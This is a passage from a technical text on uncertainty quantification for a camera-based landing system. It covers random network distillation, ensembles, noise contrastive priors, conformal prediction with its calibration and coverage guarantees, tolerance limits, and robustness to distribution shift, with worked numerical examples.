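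### A prior made of straight lines

A prior that can be worked out by hand shows why the method works and what it assumes. Suppose the camera's bias in metres is a + bx, where x is the distance from the runway in kilometres and a and b are independent draws from a standard Gaussian. With one training point at 1 km, the posterior variance at distance x is (x − 1)²/2, which is zero at 1 km and 2 m² at 3 km.

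The best predictor at 3 km is the posterior mean, which is twice the value at 1 km. If the random function has a = 0.5 and b = −1, its values at 1 km and 3 km are −0.5 and −2.5. The best predictor outputs −1.0 at 3 km, so the squared gap is 2.25 m². Over many random functions, the squared gap averages 2 m². A cruder predictor that outputs the 1 km value at every distance has a gap of 2b at 3 km, and the square of that gap averages 4 m². The extra 2 m² equals the cruder predictor's average squared distance from the posterior mean, which agrees with the identity.

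With a second training point at 2 km, a predictor that fits a straight line through both points reproduces the random function everywhere. The gap is zero at 3 km and at 300 km. A gap of zero is correct if the camera's bias is a straight line, because two exact readings then determine it.

If the bias is actually 0.1x², the exact readings are 0.1 m at 1 km and 0.4 m at 2 km. The line through them gives 1.3 m at 5 km, but the true bias there is 2.5 m. The estimate is off by 1.2 m, yet the stated epistemic uncertainty is zero. The guarantee still holds because it refers to the posterior under the straight-line prior, which also has zero variance.

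The scale of the prior matters just as much. If the random functions vary by about 0.1 m between images and the camera's bias varies by about 1 m, the uncertainty estimate far from the data will be about ten times too small. A nominal 90% interval for the bias would then contain it about 13% of the time. Training more pairs won't help. Collecting labels that contradict the prior won't help either, because the procedure doesn't use the labels.

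Noise in the labels causes a further mismatch. Training a predictor on the random function's exact outputs is like observing the true function without noise. Suppose the bias at one distance has a prior variance of 1 m², and engineers take four readings there, each with a noise variance of 1 m². The posterior variance is 0.2 m², but the gap between a well-trained predictor and the random function is zero. Adding noise of the same size to the predictor's targets would fix this. The proof still works if F stands for the noisy values.

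### One pair of networks

Even when a guarantee holds for the expected gap, the gap from a single pair can be far off. With a perfect predictor and a Gaussian process prior, the gap from one pair with one output is a Gaussian draw with the posterior's variance, so its square is smaller than that variance 68% of the time. If an engineer used the squared gap as the variance in a nominal 90% interval for the unknown function, coverage would be about 65%, even if the prior were exactly right. Averaging the squared gap over ten independent outputs raises coverage to about 87%.

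Ciosek and colleagues deal with this by adding a margin based on Chebyshev's inequality, by which a random quantity lands more than k standard deviations from its mean with a probability of at most 1/k². If s is the standard deviation of the averaged squared gap, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

m(x) + s/√δ ≥ posterior variance.

This holds even for one pair, though the margin may be large. For δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.5 standard deviations, which is 6.3 times the posterior variance with a perfect predictor and one output. Averaging over 100 independent outputs, from one pair or several, reduces the margin to 0.63 times the posterior variance.

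The paper's formula for this bound uses an upper limit on the variance where it should use the standard deviation. The two have different units, so the printed margin can be too small or too large. If the posterior variance is 0.02 m² and there is one output, the correct margin is 0.126 m², but the printed formula gives 0.0036, which is far too small. With larger values, such as the 2 m² in the straight-line example, the printed margin would be too large.

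In practice, s is unknown. The β·v(x) term replaces it with an estimate based on how much the B gaps vary, and the engineer chooses β. The guarantee holds only if β is large enough for the true s. With a single pair, there is no variation to measure.

Subtracting e weakens the guarantee further. A perfect predictor has no gap on the training inputs, so e measures the real predictor's error there. But e is an average over the training set, and the predictor's error may be smaller at some inputs. Suppose that at one input the posterior variance is 0.10 m² and the predictor's squared distance from the posterior mean is 0.05 m², so the expected gap is 0.15 m². If e is 0.12 m² and β is zero, the estimate is about 0.03 m², less than a third of the posterior variance. An engineer who needs a conservative estimate should not subtract e, even though this makes the estimate wider.

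### More data should shrink the estimate

An estimate that always returned a huge variance would also be conservative, so Ciosek and colleagues also prove that the estimated uncertainty converges to zero as data accumulate, a property they call concentration. The predictor has to match the random function closely on the training inputs, and the networks can't be so flexible that a good match there is no evidence of a good match on other inputs. The average gap between predictor and random function on new inputs from the same source then approaches the gap on the training inputs.

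The theorem concerns an average over inputs like those in the training data. A million more pictures of dry runways should bring the estimate close to zero on dry runways, but the theorem does not cover snowy ones. A low estimate on snowy runways could mean that the predictor has learned something that carries over to snow, or that both networks ignore the features that make snow different.

### Tests on images

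Ciosek and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained on four of the classes, then checked whether the uncertainty was higher for images from the other six and from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

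With B = 1, random priors had AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.82 to 0.88 for plain deep ensembles. However, an ensemble of one network has no disagreement to measure, so its uncertainty must come from the classifier's own probability scores. With B = 10, random priors nearly tied with ensembles whose members had adversarial training, which adds slightly altered images chosen to cause mistakes. The advantage of random priors is therefore mostly efficiency, since one pair of networks gave a signal that otherwise required several classifiers.

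The predictors in these tests didn't fit their targets perfectly. To see what would happen if they did, Ciosek and colleagues cut the training set to 75 images, few enough for the predictor to fit almost exactly. Random priors then beat the other methods more clearly. A real image classifier would need far more training images, so this result mainly shows how much incomplete training may be limiting the method's performance.

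None of these tests measured the coverage of an interval. AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so dividing all of them by 1,000 would leave it unchanged. The calibration test checked whether accuracy rises when the classifier labels only the images with lower uncertainty, which also depends only on the order. A landing system could use such a ranking to reject strange images, but not to justify a protection level of 8 m.

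### How the gap relates to an ensemble

The 2020 paper presents random priors as a way to avoid the overconfidence of deep ensembles. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two methods measure the same thing when the networks are infinitely wide.

As a network gets wider, each weight moves less during training. In the limit, the network behaves like a linear function of its weights, and two fixed functions describe what it learns. One is κ(x, x′), the covariance between an untrained network's outputs at inputs x and x′. The other is the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), which determines how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. If a network starts as f₀ and trains fully on inputs X with labels Y, its final output at x is

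f(x) = f₀(x) + A·(Y − f₀(X)), where A = Θ(x, X)·Θ(X, X)⁻¹.

The weights in A depend only on the inputs. All members of an ensemble have the same A and Y, so they differ only in f₀(x) − A·f₀(X), the part of each network's random initialization that remains after training.

In random network distillation, the labels are the outputs of the random function g. If the predictor starts as u₀, substituting g(X) for Y gives a final gap of

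d₀(x) − A·d₀(X), where d₀ = u₀ − g.

This is the same expression, with d₀ in place of f₀. Since d₀ is the difference between two independent random networks, it has twice the variance of one when their architectures are identical, so the expected squared gap is exactly twice the ensemble's variance. The random function and the predictor's random start each contribute half. One corollary in the paper omits the factor of 2 from this equality, but its proof divides by 2, and the paper's main theorem on networks with several outputs includes the factor.

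That theorem covers the whole distribution of the estimate, not just its mean. In the infinite-width limit, a network's outputs are independent of one another even when they share hidden layers. Half the average squared gap over K outputs then has the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 separately trained networks. So one pair with ten outputs gives as noisy an estimate as an ensemble of 11 networks, with a standard deviation of about 45% of the true variance. Reducing that to 10% takes 200 outputs. In networks of ordinary width, the outputs share learned features and are probably not independent, so the standard deviation with 200 outputs may be above 10%.

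The same algebra explains randomised prior functions, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer introduced in 2018. Each member of their ensemble is the sum of a fixed random network p and a trainable network, and the sum has to fit the real labels. The trainable part therefore learns Y − p(X). If it starts at zero and is very wide, the member's final output is

A·Y + [p(x) − A·p(X)].

The first term is the same for every member, so the ensemble's spread comes only from the bracket, which is the gap between a random function and its imitation. This spread is the quantity that Ciosek and colleagues measure, but here the ensemble also produces a prediction.

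### Which posterior the ensemble matches

Zanger and colleagues point out that the variance of an ordinary ensemble is not the posterior variance of any standard Bayesian model, because its formula mixes κ and Θ. It can still be compared with two such posterior variances.

The first takes κ as the prior covariance, so the prior is the distribution of untrained networks. An ensemble's variance can't be smaller than this posterior's variance, because the identity of Ciosek and colleagues applies directly to the ensemble if we treat f₀ as the random prior function and A·f₀(X) as a predictor that imitates it.

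The second takes Θ as the prior covariance. Θ is the sum of κ, which comes from the network's last layer, and a part from the earlier layers. Replacing κ with Θ in the ensemble's formula gives exactly the posterior variance under Θ. Since the earlier layers can only add variance, the ensemble's variance can't be larger than this posterior's.

So in this limit, the same ensemble is conservative relative to the first prior but overconfident relative to the second if the earlier layers contribute anything at x. The table gives an invented example in which the image is so unlike the training data that A is practically zero, the last layer contributes a variance of 1 m², and the earlier layers contribute 1.5 m².

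| Estimate | Variance (m²) | 90% half-width (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior with prior κ | 1.0 | 1.64 |
| Ensemble | 1.0 | 1.64 |
| Squared gap, not halved | 2.0 | 2.33 |
| Posterior with prior Θ | 2.5 | 2.60 |

The ensemble's nominal 90% interval has about 70% coverage if errors follow the posterior under Θ, and 90% if they follow the posterior under κ. In the second case, using the squared gap without halving it gives 98% coverage. The resulting interval is wider than its 90% label implies, unless the engineer knows about the factor of 2 and reports it.

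This makes it hard to say in general that random priors are conservative and ensembles are not. For very wide networks that predict numbers, both are conservative relative to the same prior and differ only by a known factor. The better results of 2020 probably came from conditions the theory leaves out. Those networks had ordinary widths and learned features from the data. The ensembles consisted of classifiers, and at B = 1 they had no variance.

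### Changing the random function to match a posterior

Zanger and colleagues also show how to get the posterior under Θ exactly. The final gap depends on the covariance of the initial gap, so they choose a random function that makes this covariance equal to Θ. The predictor's starting output already supplies the last layer's part. The new target supplies the rest:

g̃(x) = ∇u(x)·ψ.

Here, ∇u(x) is the gradient of the untrained predictor's output with respect to its weights, and ψ is a vector of fresh random numbers, with zeros in the positions of the last layer. After training, the variance of the gap is

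Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X)·Θ(X, X)⁻¹·Θ(X, x),

which is the standard formula for a Gaussian process posterior with exact observations. Each output's gap is now a random draw from that posterior, centred on zero. Adding it to an estimate of the posterior mean gives one plausible version of the unknown function, and K outputs give K such versions from a single pair of networks.

This removes the excess variance that the original method adds when its predictor differs from the posterior mean. But an exact posterior leaves no margin for error. If the prior is too narrow or the predictor stops training early, the uncertainty estimate may be too small to cover the real errors.

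To test the theory, Zanger and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on ten synthetic data points and compared an ensemble of 512 networks with a single pair of networks with 512 outputs. On 5,000 test points, the two sets of variances grew closer as the networks got wider, for both the standard and the modified target. This supports the algebra but is weak evidence about how a large vision network trained on real images would behave. The proofs assume that networks don't learn features, that training takes tiny steps and uses the whole data set at each one, and that the data stay fixed. Zanger and colleagues describe the behaviour of practical networks as an open question.

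Other recent methods use the same theory to avoid training an ensemble from scratch. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to output the variance that an infinite ensemble would have, using kernel similarities between inputs as targets. The model can also learn from unlabelled data collected where it will operate, such as pictures of snowy runways whose true offsets nobody has measured. It detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as ensemble-based methods, and sometimes better. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) replaces a trained network with a linear approximation and uses gradient descent to draw samples that approximate a Gaussian process posterior. Wilson and colleagues report that this takes several times less computation than competing methods.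 Both methods aim to match a reference closely rather than overestimate uncertainty.

### Training a network to give wide answers

A more direct approach is to teach the main network to report high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, make unfamiliar inputs by adding random noise to real ones. In the simplest version, the network outputs a mean and a variance, and its training loss has two parts:

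loss = −(average log-probability of the real labels) + γ·(average mismatch on noisy inputs).

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It compares the network's output on a noisy input with a wide Gaussian centred on the original label. The engineer chooses the width of that Gaussian, the amount of input noise and the weight γ. Hafner and colleagues expect that training for high uncertainty just outside the data will also raise uncertainty further away, so they don't try to generate every kind of strange input.

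If the noise added to the inputs is too weak, the network can't distinguish the altered inputs from real ones and becomes too uncertain about both. Suppose the camera's real error has a standard deviation of 1 m, the wide Gaussian has one of 10 m, and γ is 0.1. If the two sets of inputs overlap completely, the loss is lowest at a variance of (1² + 0.1 × 10²)/1.1 = 10 m², so the network predicts a standard deviation of 3.2 m on every dry runway. It helps to separate epistemic uncertainty from noise in the data. Hafner and colleagues' main version does this by applying the wide Gaussian only to the network's uncertainty about the mean.

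They tested the method on records of flight delays, with 700,000 flights for training and 100,000 later ones for testing. Each model began with ten labelled flights and repeatedly selected ten more to train on, favouring those with high epistemic uncertainty and low predicted noise. A Bayesian neural network fitted its training flights about as well without the added loss as with it. On the test flights, however, the predictions of the network without the loss became steadily worse by a measure that penalises confident mistakes, while the network with the loss did much better. The method also worked with a range of noise levels.

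When the models trained on all 700,000 flights, the difference disappeared. Both versions scored 4.38 on that measure, and the typical error was slightly lower without the added loss (24.59 minutes against 24.71). Hafner and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates are not necessary when the training set is large and resembles the test data. The method is therefore most useful where data are scarce or the test cases differ from the training data, which is also where its assumptions matter most. For example, adding random noise to a picture of a dry runway doesn't make it look much like a snowy one. No theorem guarantees that the resulting uncertainty will be at least as large as any reference.

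Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, use a similar approach for classification. Their Prior Networks are unrelated to random prior functions. A Prior Network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities. With three classes, the parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give each class a probability of one third. But (1, 1, 1) means that any set of probabilities is equally plausible, as for an unfamiliar image, while (100, 100, 100) means that the classes are evenly mixed, as for a familiar but ambiguous image. Training pushes the network towards a sharp distribution on normal data and a flat one on examples from outside it. As with noise contrastive priors, someone has to decide in advance what unfamiliar inputs look like.

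## Setting the width from held-out data

A random prior that doesn't suit the camera gives uncertainties on the wrong scale. Conformal calibration, which corrected the language models' overconfident intervals, sets the scale from held-out examples, called calibration data. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, works with any predictor and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. The version in Hulsman (2022), *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, amounts to four steps when the predictor outputs a single number:

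1. Train the predictor on one part of the data.
2. Run it on the other part, the n calibration examples, and give each a score, such as the size of the error |y − ŷ|.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and find the one with rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Report each new prediction plus or minus that score.

The ten runway approaches in the first table had absolute errors between 0.2 m and 4.8 m. For a nominal level of 90%, the rank is ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, so the half-width is the largest error, 4.8 m. An interval of ±1.8 m covered nine of the ten, but a rule that takes the ninth-smallest of ten scores has an average coverage of only 9/11, or 82%. For a nominal level of 95%, the rank is 11, but there are only ten scores, so the method returns the entire range of possible values. A finite interval requires at least 9 calibration examples at 90%, 19 at 95%,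 and 9,999,999 if the interval may miss only once in ten million cases.

If the score is the plain error, every interval has the same width. *Neural Networks based Conformal Prediction for Pipeline Structural Response* (El Mekkaoui, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) instead divides each error by the network's predicted standard deviation σ̂(x). If the chosen score is q, the interval for a new input is ŷ ± q·σ̂(x), which is wider where σ̂(x) is larger. Any constant factor in σ̂ cancels out, so only its relative size across inputs matters. For example, if a random prior gives a σ̂ that is ten times too small everywhere, the scores, including q, are ten times too large and the interval doesn't change.

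Another common choice starts from a model that predicts a lower and an upper quantile. The score is the distance by which the true value falls outside that range, and it is negative when the value falls inside. Calibration then moves both ends outwards if the predicted ranges were too narrow and inwards if they were too wide.

### Why coverage holds on average

The proof relies only on exchangeability. If the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions when we sort all the scores together. The new value lies inside the interval exactly when its score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, which means that it takes one of the first k positions. So

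P(new value inside) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties between scores can only raise this probability. Hulsman notes that without ties, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so with many examples it exceeds the target only slightly.

A poor predictor makes the intervals wide but doesn't affect the proof. If conditions change after calibration, the new score is no longer equally likely to take any position, so the proof fails.

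### Why one landing system may fall short

The probability in this proof is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. But an airline calibrates its system once, then uses the resulting width for years. If its test flights happened to have unusually small errors, every later interval is too narrow.

We can calculate how often this happens. Let F(s) be the probability that a new score is at most s. When scores are continuous, the values F(S₁), …, F(Sₙ) for the calibration examples are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage of the deployed system is the k-th smallest of them. It falls below 1 − α exactly when at least k of the n numbers do, and each does so with probability 1 − α. Therefore

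P(deployed coverage < 1 − α) = P(Bin(n, 1−α) ≥ k),

where Bin(n, 1−α) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability 1 − α.

For 100 examples and a 90% level, k is 91 and 45% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%. One in twenty gives coverage below 85%. More data make the shortfalls smaller but not rarer. With 1,000 examples, 48% of calibration sets still give coverage below 90%, but only one in twenty gives coverage below about 88.4%.

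The k-th smallest of n such random numbers follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whose mean is k/(n+1). *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) says that the usual guarantee controls only this mean, while the distribution's lower tail gives how often bad calibration sets occur. If scores can tie, the Beta distribution becomes a lower bound on coverage, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

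### Choosing a higher rank

A conservative engineer can limit the chance of a bad calibration set to some small δ. The formula above shows how: choose the smallest rank k for which

P(Bin(n, 1−α) ≥ k) ≤ δ.

For n = 100, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, rank 95 narrowly misses this requirement, because coverage has a 5.8% chance of falling below 90%. Rank 96 reduces that chance to 2.4% and meets the requirement. If the camera's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m, moving from rank 91 to rank 96 widens a typical interval from ±1.65 m to ±1.96 m. Being fairly sure of at least 90% coverage therefore requires wider intervals, which cover 95% on average.

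| Calibration examples | Usual rank | Chance of coverage below 90% | Stricter rank | Chance of coverage below 90% | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 45% | 96 | 2.4% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 48% | 916 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 50% | 9,050 | 4.9% | 1.5% |

The extra width from using the stricter rank shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. With a thousand examples, the stricter rank adds little width, so there seems to be little reason for a safety-critical system to use the ordinary one.

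The exact binomial calculation gives narrower intervals than Hoeffding's inequality. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) credits Vovk with a 2012 bound that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the miss rate. For 100 examples, the margin is 12 percentage points, more than the whole 10% allowance, so no finite interval would pass. For 1,000 examples, the required rank is about 940, instead of 916 with the exact calculation.

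Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression*, study how far the interval's length is from that of the ideal interval, which runs between the true quantiles. Their upper bound on the average difference, for n training examples and m calibration examples, is of the order of

1/√n + 1/(α²n) + 1/√m + exp(−α²m).

The terms with α show why high coverage levels require so much calibration data. α²m reaches 1 with 100 calibration examples at α = 0.1, but only with 10,000 at α = 0.01. The result assumes that the true quantiles are linear in the inputs and that the outcomes have a limited range. It is also only an upper bound, so real intervals may stabilize with fewer examples.

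### The 59 runs

The stricter rule is much older than conformal prediction. Hulsman traces it to Wilks, who in 1941 used two values of a sorted sample as the ends of an interval that would contain at least a stated share of the population with a stated confidence. Statisticians call these ends tolerance limits. Wilks showed that the share an interval contains has the same distribution for any continuous population. Wald extended the method to several variables in 1943, and Tukey to regions of any shape in 1947.

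Suppose an engineer simulates an accident n times with randomly drawn inputs and reports the highest strain on a pipe as an upper limit. The limit covers less than 95% of possible outcomes only if all n runs fell in the lowest 95%, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59, so 59 runs are enough to say, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of outcomes lie below the highest one seen. Conformal prediction would require only 19 runs, because the highest of 19 covers 95% of outcomes on average, but that limit would cover less than 95% in 38% of cases.

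Fifty-nine runs is the minimum, and it gives a loose limit. If strain has a Gaussian distribution, its true 95th percentile is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of 59 runs averages about 2.3. With 1,000 runs, the engineer could use the 962nd-lowest value, which is about 1.76 standard deviations above the mean. The formula that gives 59 runs also gives the 30 million landings without a miss required for a rate of one in ten million.

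Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, derives the same binomial formula for control engineering and shows how to combine limits on several outputs. The miss rates add up, as do the chances of a bad calibration set. Suppose a camera's sideways and height intervals each miss at most 5% of the time, with 97.5% confidence. Both intervals then contain the truth in at least 90% of approaches, with 95% confidence, however the two errors are related. This takes at least 72 calibration flights, compared with 29 for a single 90% interval.

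The sample size in these calculations is the number of independent examples, which in many data sets is smaller than the number of rows. El Mekkaoui and colleagues wanted intervals for a neural network that predicts how a subsea pipeline responds when a ship's anchor hooks it. They had about 500 simulation runs with ten data points each, and they kept all the points from a run in the same part of the split. Each calibration set held about 500 points from 50 runs. If the ten errors within a run were identical, an engineer who treated the 500 points as independent would take rank 462 and expect at most a 5% chance of falling short. But that score would belong to the 47th of 50 runs, and the actual chance would be 25%. Frames from the same landing approach raise the same problem because they share the same haze and camera mount.

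### Groups that the average hides

Even a lucky calibration set gives the intended coverage only on average over inputs. Suppose 90% of approaches are to dry runways, where the camera's error has a standard deviation of 1 m, and 10% are to snowy ones, where it is 4 m. An interval of ±2.02 m covers 90% of approaches overall, but 95.7% of the dry ones and only 38.7% of the snowy ones. A larger calibration set would bring the estimated interval closer to ±2.02 m, so this gap would remain.

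Engineers can calibrate dry and snowy approaches separately, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction. The half-width becomes 1.64 m for dry approaches and 6.58 m for snowy ones. The average rises only from 2.02 m to 2.14 m, because most flights need a narrower interval than before.

Calibrating each group separately takes more data. A thousand calibration flights would include about 100 on snow, so the stricter rule would widen the snow interval by 19%, to about ±7.9 m. Reducing that increase to 5% would require 10,000 flights, unless the engineers specifically sought out snow. Each group needs at least 29 examples for a 90% interval with 95% confidence. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as snow, darkness and crosswind, make 1,024 groups, which would require nearly 30,000 flights even if they were spread evenly. Having more groups also raises the chance that at least one falls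 short. If each of 20 groups has a 5% chance of falling short, the chance that at least one does is 64%. To be 95% sure of all 20, the engineers would have to set δ at 0.25% for each, which raises the minimum from 29 examples per group to 57.

No useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible image under every distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reports a proof by Vovk, and by Lei and Wasserman, that any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input if no single input has a positive probability of occurring.

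This is because the data can't rule out large errors in a small enough region. Suppose a group of very similar images makes up one millionth of all approaches. A set of 1,000 calibration flights has a 99.9% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, the method gives the same interval whether the camera's error on those images is 1 m or 1,000 m. Since the guarantee has to hold in both cases, the interval must nearly always be wide enough for both. The same argument applies to errors larger than 1,000 m.

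This result does not apply to groups such as snowy runways, which are common enough to appear in the data. Assuming that errors change smoothly between similar images also helps, but then the guarantee depends on the assumption and holds only as the data grow without limit. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites work showing that even some weaker versions of the requirement cannot be met. In practice, a good score removes much of the difference in coverage between groups. If σ̂(x) were four times as large on snow as on dry asphalt, a single calibration of the scaled errors would give 90% coverage on both. No theorem ensures that σ̂ scales this way, so the engineers still need some snowy flights to check it.

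### From an interval to a failure probability

A landing system already has an alert limit, so its designers may prefer to fix the interval at that limit and estimate how often the error will exceed it. In *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023) do this by reversing the usual conformal procedure. They find the widest conformal interval that fits inside the fixed one and report its miss rate as a bound on the failure probability.

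For a limit of ±10 m on every approach, this comes down to counting. If r of the n calibration errors exceed 10 m, the widest interval that fits has rank n − r, and its miss rate is

(r + 1)/(n + 1).

The estimate is 0.40% with three such errors in 1,000 flights and 0.10% with none. If the true failure probability is p, then r averages np, so the estimate averages (np + 1)/(n + 1), which is never less than p. Without the 1 in the numerator, as in a simplified formula in an appendix to the paper, the estimate averages slightly less than p and is zero after a test with no failures.

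The bound holds only on average over calibration sets, and Singh and colleagues criticize an earlier method for treating the estimate from a single set as a bound. If the true failure probability is 0.35%, the estimate from 1,000 flights falls below it 32% of the time. A designer who wants 95% confidence can use the binomial formula again, which gives an upper bound of 0.77% after three failures and 0.30% after none.

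The method assumes that the data are exchangeable, or that the engineer knows how much the inputs have changed. To test it, Singh and colleagues simulated outcomes from two input variables, so they could measure the true failure rate. The outcomes had a standard deviation of about 20, and a prediction counted as a failure if it was off by more than 10. They fitted four kinds of model to between 100 and 1,000 data points, with 100 random splits for each combination. On average, the method overstated the failure probability in every case, as intended. Estimates from split conformal prediction varied more between splits than those from variants that reuse the data for both training and calibration, but the difference shrank with more data.

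The paper's theorem also covers limits that vary with the input, but it appears to be wrong in that case. Suppose half of all approaches are in fog, where the camera is always off by 2 m and the limit is 1 m. In the other half, the camera is exact and the limit is 3 m. Every foggy approach fails, so the failure probability is 50%. But the method compares each limit with the errors from all approaches together. Half of those errors exceed 1 m and none exceeds 3 m, so with plenty of data the estimate is about 25%. Dividing each error by its own limit before calibration solves the problem, because the engineer then counts the ratios above 1 and the argument for a fixed limit applies.

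### Whether a Bayesian reading gives safer or tighter intervals

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, argue that users need a statement about the calibration data they actually have, not an average over data sets they might have had. Their method works for any bounded loss, such as the share of objects in a photograph that a prediction set leaves out. It sorts the n observed losses and adds the largest possible loss B as a final value. It then multiplies the sorted losses by random weights that sum to 1:

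L⁺ = U₁·ℓ₍₁₎ + … + Uₙ·ℓ₍ₙ₎ + Uₙ₊₁·B.

The weights represent the unknown amounts of probability in the gaps between one observed loss and the next. They follow a Dirichlet distribution under which every possible split is equally likely. L⁺ counts each gap at the larger of its two end values, so it errs on the high side. Requiring the mean of L⁺ to be at most α gives ordinary conformal prediction. Snell and Griffiths instead require L⁺ to be at most α with 95% probability.

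When the loss is 1 for an interval that misses the truth and 0 for one that contains it, this rule gives the same interval as Wilks's tolerance limits. If k of the n scores lie within the threshold, L⁺ is the sum of n + 1 − k weights, and this sum follows the same Beta distribution as the miss rate of a deployed system. Both methods therefore select rank 96 out of 100.

It does help with losses between 0 and 1. In an experiment on photographs with several objects each, Snell and Griffiths drew 10,000 random calibration sets of 1,000 images. The ordinary method exceeded the target loss in 43.8% of them, with an average of 2.93 labels per prediction set. Their rule reduced that to 5.1% with only 4% more labels, an average of 3.04. A method that used Hoeffding's inequality never exceeded the target but needed 3.57 labels. With very little data, their rule was much more cautious than intended.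 In a simulation with ten calibration examples and a target loss of 0.4, it exceeded the target in 0.11% of trials, when 5% would have been acceptable, and its average loss was only 0.18.

Snell and Griffiths say that their bound holds for any prior consistent with the calibration data, but this can't be true for someone with strong prior knowledge. Suppose an engineer knows from 100,000 earlier flights that the camera's error exceeds 2 m in 20% of approaches. In a new sample of 100 flights, only four errors exceed 2 m. The rule would give a more than 95% chance that the miss rate is below 10%, but the engineer should still believe that it is close to 20%. The Dirichlet weights describe the gaps between losses before anyone has seen the losses, and the rule keeps the same weights afterwards. The guarantee about repeated calibration still holds, since it needs no prior.

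A Bayesian model can make intervals tighter by supplying a better score. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, score each possible outcome by its predictive density under the model. The conformal step guarantees average coverage whatever the prior, and a good model reduces the width. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) adds that, under some technical conditions, this score gives the best sets on average among all those with the required coverage, when the average is taken under the model. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) combines calibration by group with hierarchical models, which let small groups borrow information from larger ones. A model could then use dry landings to improve its predictions for snowy ones without risking coverage on the snowy ones.

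There is little evidence of a gain in ordinary problems. On the diabetes records, Wu and colleagues compared several methods at a nominal level of 80%. Ordinary split conformal prediction had an average width of 1.81, Snell and Griffiths's rule 1.83, and their own method 1.87. The last two were supposed to reach 80% coverage with 80% confidence. With about 77 calibration patients, such a rule should average about 84% coverage, but the two methods averaged 79.3% and 80.1%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they met the stricter guarantee. A Bayesian method that reuses all the data for training and calibration had an average width of 1.80, nearly the same as split conformal prediction, but its width varied less than half as much between splits. It took almost eight seconds to calibrate, compared with a few thousandths of a second.

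The gain is much larger when there are two separate likely values. In a simulation with two peaks, Wu and colleagues cut the average size of their sets from 4.82 to 2.07 by allowing a set to have two pieces, which could leave out the unlikely values in between. Similarly, if a line in a landing camera's image could be either the runway edge or a taxiway line, the system could report that the aircraft is either about 2 m or about 13 m from the centreline. A navigation filter with a second sensor could then rule one of them out.

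## Taking the worst case over a set of distributions

Conformal intervals keep their coverage only while new cases resemble the calibration data, and Bayesian intervals are reliable only if the prior is. An engineer who doubts either assumption can replace the single assumed distribution with a set of plausible ones, then report an interval, or a bound on risk, that holds for all of them. The result is conservative as long as the set contains the true distribution, even if the engineer doesn't know which one it is.

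### When conditions change after calibration

One way to define the set is by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the landing system's approaches in service differ from its calibration flights by at most ε in this distance. A miss is an event, so its probability can rise by at most ε. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a conformal method's coverage after such a shift is at least 1 − α − ε. To keep coverage at least 1 − α, the engineer calibrates for a miss rate of α − ε.

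With α = 0.10 and ε = 0.04, that means calibrating at 94%. If the calibration errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m, the half-width grows from 1.64 m to 1.88 m.

| Largest shift ε | Calibrate at | Half-width (m) | Fewest calibration flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.64 | 9 |
| 0.04 | 94% | 1.88 | 16 |
| 0.08 | 98% | 2.33 | 49 |
| 0.09 | 99% | 2.58 | 99 |
| 0.099 | 99.9% | 3.29 | 999 |
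| 0.10 or more | 100% | unlimited | none suffices |

In the last row, where ε = 0.10, the set includes a distribution with errors of a kilometre or more in one approach out of ten. Those approaches use up the whole allowance for misses, so the interval must contain every other possible error, and only the entire range of values does that.

These figures are averages over calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration flights, using the 941st-smallest error gives at least 94% coverage on average. An engineer who wants 95% confidence of at least 94% coverage from one particular calibration set should use the 953rd.

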